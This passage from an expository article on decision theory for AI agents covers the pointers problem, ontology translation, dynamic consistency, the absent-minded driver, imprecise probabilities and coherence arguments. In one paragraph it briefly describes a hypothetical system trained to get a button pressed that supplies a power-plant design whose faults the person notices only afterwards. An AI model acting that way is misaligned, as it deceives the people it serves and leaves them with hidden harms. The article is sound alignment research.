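de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change. He also notes that, in practice, designers could write the utility function for one model they understand and translate it into every other model the agent might adopt before they turn it on. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start and would never face a crisis.

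### The pointers problem

The same difficulty arises when one agent tries to serve another whose model differs from its own. John Wentworth's post *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats a person as an expected utility maximiser whose utility depends mostly on hidden variables in the person's model, such as other people's happiness. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy, even if they will never find out which is true. But some of these variables may not correspond to anything in the world, as in Wentworth's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

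He asks which features of the world, or of another model, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and what it means for them to correspond. These variables seem to the person to point to real things, hence the name "pointers". Suppose a villager wants the spirit in the village well to be content. In the villager's model, offerings please the spirit, and a contented spirit keeps the water clean. A helper with a better model knows about bacteria and cracks in the well's lining, but that model has no variable for a spirit.

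| What "the spirit is content" might correspond to | What the helper should do |
|---|---|
| The water is clean | Repair the lining |
| Someone has made the offerings | Make the offerings |
| The villager believes that the spirit is content | Reassure the villager |
| Nothing | Neither help nor hinder, as far as this goal is concerned |

The villager would reject the third reading, since they want the spirit to be content whatever they believe. A procedure like de Blanc's might select the first, because clean water behaves most like the contented spirit of the old model. But a villager who cared about the spirit for its own sake, and about the water only as a sign of its mood, would have no reason to accept that choice.

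*The Pointers Problem* presents this as a dilemma for an AI system meant to help people. The system's predictions may be wrong if it plans with the person's model, but the person's utility function may be undefined in the system's own model. Asking the person to rank the system's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem, because the person's model may not include those actions. For example, someone from before modern science could not have evaluated a plan involving genetic engineering.

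Wentworth is more hopeful about variables such as "tree". Trees are a pattern that occurs in many places, and studying one helps to predict others, so an agent with a very different model would probably recognise the pattern too. Hibbard's model-based utility relies on such matches when the agent must find the variable that fits its designers' description.

Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied by separating what a person values from whose beliefs the system should use. An expected-utility maximiser wants others to act on its probabilities as well as its utilities. If the system believed that the moon was made of blue cheese and the person didn't trust that belief, its plans would be bad by the person's standards even if it had learned their utility function perfectly. If the person does trust the system's way of learning, a system that starts from the person's beliefs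 will trust that way of learning too. Demski means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection, not their actual beliefs, which are often badly mistaken.

He also doubts that a general matching procedure should decide what happens when a variable corresponds to nothing. People often discover that something they valued does not exist, and the system should learn how they would want to handle that. The villager might decide that the water was what mattered, or keep making the offerings as a tradition. Wentworth still expects a general method to find most correspondences and report an error when there is none, but he agrees that nobody has an obviously correct way to handle the errors.

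Another participant in the discussion argued that an advanced system could find the right variables simply by understanding what people mean in English, and that making it care about them was a separate problem. Wentworth responded to the second point, saying that a system trained to make someone press a button might understand a request for a power plant perfectly but supply a design whose faults the person won't notice until after pressing it. Others denied that finding the variables was easy, since the system might use the same words as people for different concepts.

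### Fixing the translation in advance

Kosoy later proposed a way for an agent to keep one utility function while it learns, even if the function depends on hidden variables. The agent starts with a permanent model that contains whatever its rewards refer to but specifies little about how those things behave. Every hypothesis it considers is a more detailed model with a map back to the permanent one, and the map must be consistent with the dynamics of both. The reward for a detailed state is the reward for the permanent state it maps to. This resembles de Blanc's use of φ, except that the map is part of each hypothesis, so the agent never has to search for one when it changes hypotheses.

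De Blanc's corridor shows why the permanent model must leave so much unspecified. In the original four-square model, a step right from the second square always leads to the third, but in the real corridor it leads to a middle square. If we count the middle square as part of the second, that step leaves the agent on the second square, which the original model forbids. If we count it as part of the third, the next step right leaves the agent on the third square, which the model also forbids. A permanent model would have to allow a step to leave the agent on what the model counts as the same square, even when the agent isn't at an end of the corridor.

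With that allowance, the agent can treat the two readings as separate hypotheses. An agent that wanted to stand on the third square would then value the middle square according to the probability it assigns to the reading on which that square counts as the third. If it considers both readings equally probable, it gives the middle square a utility of 0.5, the same value as de Blanc's procedure does. Kosoy leaves open what such an agent can be sure of learning when no observation distinguishes its hypotheses. In the corridor, the middle square looks the same on both readings, so no observation can change the odds the agent started with.

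## Whether the agent's choices stay coherent over time

An agent with a single model and utility function can still fail to carry out its own plans. Whether it carries them out depends on its memory, its probabilities and how it learns, but not on how well it observes the world.

### Why poor observation does no harm

Suppose an agent has a single prior, a fixed utility function over complete outcomes, and perfect memory, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem. Before it observes anything, it chooses the plan π with the highest expected utility.

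Take any history h that has a positive probability P(h) under this plan, and let V(π | h) be the expected utility of following the plan to the end, given h. Then

EU(π) = P(h) · V(π | h) + C,

where C is the contribution of all the outcomes in which h never occurs. If the agent reached h and preferred to continue in some other way, σ, then V(σ | h) would be greater than V(π | h). But in that case the agent could have chosen a different plan at the start, which was to follow π and switch to σ if h occurs. The switch does not change C, and it does not change P(h), which depends only on what the agent does before h. The new plan would therefore have been better than π by

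P(h) · [V(σ | h) − V(π | h)].

Because π was the best plan, the agent never wants to abandon it after a history that it considered possible.

For example, suppose the agent in the three-step tiger problem hears two roars from the left and listens again, instead of opening the right-hand door as it planned. This lowers its expected reward by 7.68. Because two roars from the left have a probability of 0.37, a plan that included this extra listening would have been worth 2.86 less from the start.

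The argument does not depend on how precise the agent's instruments are. With a cruder instrument, the agent can distinguish fewer histories, so its best plan may be worth much less, but it will still carry out that plan. The model doesn't have to be correct either. An agent that overestimates its hearing will meet the tiger far too often, but it will still be following its plan. The model does have to stay the same, because a plan contains no instructions for possibilities the agent has yet to think of.

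The argument fails if the agent's utility function changes over time. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward n steps away by 1 + n. At the start, it prefers a reward of 3 at step 11 to a reward of 2 at step 10, because 3/12 is more than 2/11. At step 10, it takes the 2, because 2 is more than 3/2. A constant discount factor avoids this reversal because it keeps the ratio between the two discounted values the same however close the rewards are.

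An agent that doesn't update by Bayes' theorem can also be inconsistent. It might plan to open one door after hearing two roars from behind the other, because the expected value under its prior is 6.7. But if hearing them raises its probability that the door is safe only to 0.85, the agent now expects opening it to be worth −6.5, so it refuses.

### The absent-minded driver

The argument fails without memory because an agent instructed to switch if h occurs may not be able to tell that h has occurred. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) illustrates this with a driver in a bar planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and a driver who passes both ends up at a motel (payoff 1). The two exits look the same, and the driver will not remember whether they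 have already passed one.

If the driver always exits, the payoff is 0, and if they always continue, it is 1. They do better to choose at random. If they continue with probability p at each junction, the expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 2/3. The plan is then worth 4/3. (Randomising can improve on every definite plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice without knowing it, a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell.)

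Now the driver reaches a junction. Over many trips with this plan, they would be at the second junction twice for every three times they were at the first, so they give the first a probability of 0.6. If they continue with probability q from now on, they can expect

0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q) = 1.6 + 1.2q − 1.8q².

At a junction, the driver's expected payoff is 1.6 if they keep to the plan and 1.8 if they lower q, the probability of continuing, to 1/3. They seem to have a reason to change the plan, although they always knew they would reach a junction and so have learnt nothing. The only plan they would have no such reason to change is to continue with probability 4/9, but its expected payoff at the bar was only 1.19.

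In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry deny any inconsistency. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), the three argue that a driver at one junction controls only what happens there, and so should treat their behaviour at the other junction as fixed. If the driver exits now, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If they continue, they may still face the second junction, where the plan is worth (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2, so the expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The two acts are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

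Piccione and Rubinstein find this assumption plausible but not necessary. The driver will be in the same position at the next junction, so a change of mind now could carry over. They describe a driver who uses a program to choose between exiting and continuing. At each junction, the driver can replace it with a program that continues with a different probability from then on. If that probability is 1/3, the new program seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original.

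But the replacement stays in force at the next junction, which gives the driver a little memory that they lacked in the original problem. A driver who plans at the bar to make the replacement a quarter of the time can expect a payoff of 1.375, which is more than 4/3. The driver is therefore tempted at the junction because they have a new option, which the best plan for the new problem would have included. If changes of mind don't carry over to the next junction, Aumann and colleagues' calculation applies. The driver doesn't have to act against the best plan they could have made in either case.

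Their test alone cannot identify the best plan. Suppose the payoffs are 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 at the end. A driver who always exits gets 1 and has no reason to change, because if they continued once, they would exit at the second junction and get 0. A driver who always continues gets 2. Aumann and colleagues accept that the driver can coordinate the two choices only in advance, at the bar. The test can also reject the best plan when the driver's information is more irregular, for example if they would recognise the first junction but at the second could not rule out being at the first. Board constructs a counterexample of this general kind in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* and shows that an agent with more information may do worse.

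Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, would rule out such problems. He argues that a well-formed decision problem never has the agent face the same choice twice without knowing it, so we should model the driver as two agents, one for each junction. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Gilboa's version makes each agent equally likely to come first. It also allows a solution in which one agent exits and the other continues, for an average payoff of 2, which no actual driver could achieve.

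A simpler answer is that the driver should work out at every junction which plan would have been best at the bar, and follow it. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver* defends this answer, which follows from updateless decision theory. In that theory, an agent chooses a whole policy using its prior, instead of choosing each act based on what it has learnt. The driver then doesn't need to assign a probability to being at the first junction, though Wei Dai concedes in the comments that this is not very satisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

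Updateless agents also keep to their plans in cases where an agent with a perfect memory would not. Suppose a $20 note lies next to a glass box, and a predictor that is right 99% of the time puts $1,000 in the box if it expects the agent to leave the note on finding the box empty. Planning to leave the note in that case is worth about $1,010, and planning to take it is worth $30. But an agent that sees an empty box gains $20 by taking the note. The earlier proof applies only when the chance of reaching a history depends solely on what the agent does beforehand, whereas here the chance of finding the box empty depends on what the agent would do after finding it empty.

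### What a forgetful agent should believe

Even if the driver keeps to the plan, the value they place on the trip changes. It is 4/3 at the bar and 1.6 at the junction, so at the junction they would refuse an offer of 1.5 to give up the trip, although they would have accepted it at the bar. Aumann, Hart and Perry's companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, shows that similar changes occur in other problems with imperfect memory.

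Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, traces the paradox to an assumption about how agents should reason about where or when they are. Philosophers usually discuss this using Sleeping Beauty, who wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" think she should give heads a probability of 1/3 when she wakes, because a third of all such wakings follow heads. "Halfers" think it should stay at 1/2, because she already knew she would wake. The driver gets 0.6 by counting junctions as thirders count wakings. A halfer would not revise the chances of ending up at each destination on reaching a junction, so the trip would still be worth 4/3.

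Piccione and Rubinstein consider both kinds of belief reasonable but point out that a halfer can lose money. Suppose that at each waking someone offers Beauty a bet that pays $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs $1 if it landed tails. A halfer accepts every time. She gains $1.10 after heads but loses $2 after tails, for an average loss of 45 cents.

Forgetting can make an agent want to abandon its plan even if it never faces the same situation twice. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and can then either stop and collect 2 or enter a room where it will forget the result and have to name it. It gets 3 if it names the result correctly and nothing if it doesn't. One of its best plans is to stop if it sees heads, go on if it sees tails, and name tails in the room, which is worth 2.5 on average. Once it has seen heads, it would rather go on and name heads. But it will not remember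 this change of plan in the room, so it will say tails and get nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein note that people can sometimes forget a report but remember the conclusion they drew from it. If the agent could remember which word to say after forgetting the toss, it would get 3 every time.

Limited memory or attention can also make sound policies look biased. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes agents that lose a little utility for each piece of evidence they read. Such an agent should stop reading once it is confident enough. Two such agents with slightly different initial beliefs may therefore receive the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions, even though each is following its best policy.

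### Agents without a single probability

Perfect memory does not guarantee coherent choices if the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Learning can then make every distribution in the set more precise about some events while making the agent as a whole less certain. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, study cases in which the range of probabilities for an event widens no matter what the agent observes.

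Suppose a coin is fair, and E is an event about which the agent knows nothing except that it is independent of the coin. The agent's distributions give E every probability q from 0 to 1. Someone compares the coin with E and reports only whether they match, where a match means either heads with E true or tails with E false. The probability of a match is

½q + ½(1 − q) = ½,

whatever q is. The probability of heads given a match is therefore ½q/½ = q, and the probability of heads given a mismatch is 1 − q. Before the report, every distribution gives heads a probability of 1/2. After either report, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1.

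Now offer the agent a bet that pays 1.1 on heads and −1 on tails. The expected payoff depends on q and on what the agent has heard:

| Probability of E | Before the report | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.1 | −1 |

Under many theories, such an agent should judge each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. Wyeth and Hutter's agent, which uses the Choquet integral when its hypotheses stop predicting, does much the same. Before the report, the bet is worth 0.05 under every distribution, so an agent of this kind accepts it. After either report, the bet's worst expected payoff is −1, so the agent refuses. An agent that foresees this will pay up to 0.05 not to hear the report, whereas an agent with a single distribution never loses by receiving free information.

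The proof of consistency fails here because the agent does not use the same distribution throughout. The worst case after a match is that E is certainly false, and the worst case after a mismatch is that E is certainly true. No single distribution is the worst in both cases, so the agent can refuse the bet both times even though every distribution favours a plan of accepting it both times. This can happen even when the range is narrow. If q is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst expected payoff after either report is still −0.16.

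Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that rational agents should avoid sets of probabilities altogether. In his example, an agent knows it will be offered two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other. The first costs $10 if the claim is true and pays $15 if it is false. The second pays $15 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Together they guarantee a gain of $5, so refusing both seems irrational. An agent with a single probability for the claim will want at least one of them, because the first is favourable if the probability is below 0.6 and the second if it is above 0.4. But if the probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, neither bet is clearly favourable, and many theories would allow the agent to refuse both. Elga considers several rules that would forbid this and finds none satisfactory. For instance, a rule might require the agent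 to accept the second bet because it refused the first, but the refusal doesn't change what the second bet pays.

This counts most strongly against theories that permit any act that is best on at least one distribution. An agent that judges acts by their worst case and looks ahead will accept both bets. It foresees that if it accepts the first, it will want the second to secure the $5, and that if it refuses the first, it will also refuse the second. The match report is a harder case for this agent, because looking ahead only leads it to pay not to see the report.

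*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives a condition under which a worst-case agent stays consistent. The agent's set of distributions must contain every distribution formed by combining a probability for the report with a probability for the coin after each possible report, even if these probabilities come from different members of the set. In the example, the set would have to include a distribution on which heads is impossible whether the report is a match or a mismatch, so the coin is certain to land tails. The agent will then refuse the bet both before and after the report, which makes it consistent, but it no longer treats a fair coin as fair.

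Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on LessWrong in 2020, preserves consistency by changing the update rule. When a report rules out some outcomes, the agent removes them from each of its distributions and records, for each distribution, the expected utility that its plan would have earned in them. To evaluate an act, it adds this recorded amount to the act's expected utility over the remaining outcomes. It then chooses the act whose lowest total across the distributions is highest.

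Suppose the agent planned to accept the bet after either report, and hears that there was a match. If it accepts, its total is

½(2.1q − 1) + ½(1.1 − 2.1q) = 0.05,

where the first term is for the match and the second for the mismatch that did not happen. If it refuses, the first term is 0, and the total falls to −0.5 when q is 1. So it accepts, as planned. (The full theory also rescales these numbers, which does not affect the choice.)

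| Agent | Before the report | After a match | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single distribution, with q = 0.7 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| Worst case, with each distribution updated separately | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Worst case, under Epstein and Schneider's condition | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Infra-Bayesian | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The agent in the first row refuses after a mismatch, as it planned, and the report is worth 0.185 to it. Only the agent in the second row acts against its own plan. The infra-Bayesian agent avoids this, but with the drawback that its choice after a match depends on what it would have done after a mismatch, even though it knows no mismatch occurred.

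### From coherent choices to a goal

An agent with a goal can be coherent despite seeing very little, but coherence doesn't imply that an agent has a goal. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will waste resources. Rohin Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that every agent's choices fit some utility function if the function can take whole histories as its input. Such a function can assign a utility of 1 to a history if every act in it is what the agent would have done at that point, and 0 otherwise. The agent then maximises expected utility whatever it does, even if it is a robot that constantly twitches, which is one of Shah's examples.

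We can defend the victim of a money pump in the same way. Someone who pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, and another dollar to swap it back, may simply enjoy swapping. We can call their behaviour wasteful only if we already know something about what they want.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley raises a different objection, that an agent can avoid sure losses without maximising any utility function. His agent has incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. If it swapped freely between such options, it could end up with something worse than it started with. But it can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

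The claim that an agent maximises utility constrains its behaviour only if we restrict what the utility can depend on. Suppose an agent can walk between two rooms and can see which one it is in. Its utility is the discounted sum of a fixed reward for each room, minus a penalty of 0.1 each time it walks to the other room. This agent will never keep walking back and forth, because staying in the better room earns at least as much reward and avoids the penalty. An observer who sees it pace for hours can therefore reject the hypothesis that it maximises this kind of utility. If the reward may also depend on which room the agent was in before, pacing can be optimal. Kosoy's restriction to instrumental rewards lets an observer rule out utility maximisation in cases like this, which is impossible with the wider class of "semi-instrumental" rewards because they can make any policy optimal.

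Restricting the utility function's input is still not enough if the observer can attribute any beliefs to the agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider an observer who knows exactly how a system would respond to every sequence of inputs. The observer tries to explain this behaviour by attributing to the system a goal of succeeding at something at least once and a belief, possibly false, about its environment. They prove that some combination of goal and belief makes the behaviour uniquely optimal if and only if the behaviour is deterministic. For example, the observer can say that the twitching robot believes it will lose every chance of success if it does anything other than twitch as it does.

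McGregor and colleagues admit that explanations like this are rarely useful, and that their framework provides no way to tell which attributions are better. But it does show how closely beliefs and goals are connected. Suppose that, with probability 0.9, an agent has already succeeded and entered environment X, where act A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has failed and entered environment Y, where only act B brings success. The agent cannot tell X from Y. It only needs to succeed once, so it should choose B. An observer who thought the agent wanted to succeed now, whatever had happened before, would conclude that it believed it was probably in Y.

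An observer can provably always attribute beliefs to an optimal agent with unlimited memory such that the beliefs update by Bayes' theorem, with the added assumption by the agent that it has not yet succeeded. This result does not extend to the absent-minded driver, whose best policy is random and does not fit any attributed beliefs that update this way.

Bellot and colleagues ask how far an observer can predict an agent under much stronger assumptions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise, and knows that its beliefs about the effects of its acts are correct in the environment where the observer has watched it. In their medical example, treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%. Now suppose the system has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. Two models of the disease that fit everything observed so far disagree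 about these patients:

| The system's model | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the system has, since both lead to the same behaviour in the original environment.

The uncertainty comes from patients whose blood pressure would have been poor without the drug. They are 60% of the total, and nobody has seen how the treatments work for them once their blood pressure is good. The observer could be more certain if such patients were rare. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure without the drug, and B worked for all of them and A for half. Even if B failed for everyone else and A always worked for them, B would succeed for 90% of patients and A for 55%, so the observer could be sure the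 system would choose B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about its environment has changed, and the observer does not know what, the observer cannot rule out any decision from the agent's earlier behaviour. The same holds if the observer does not know how the agent's true utility relates to the measured one. An assumption about this relation helps a little. In the medical example, suppose that at least 90% of patients who are healthy by the measured standard are also healthy by the system's own. The observer can then put some limits on how strongly the system might prefer one treatment to the other, but they are too wide to rule out either.
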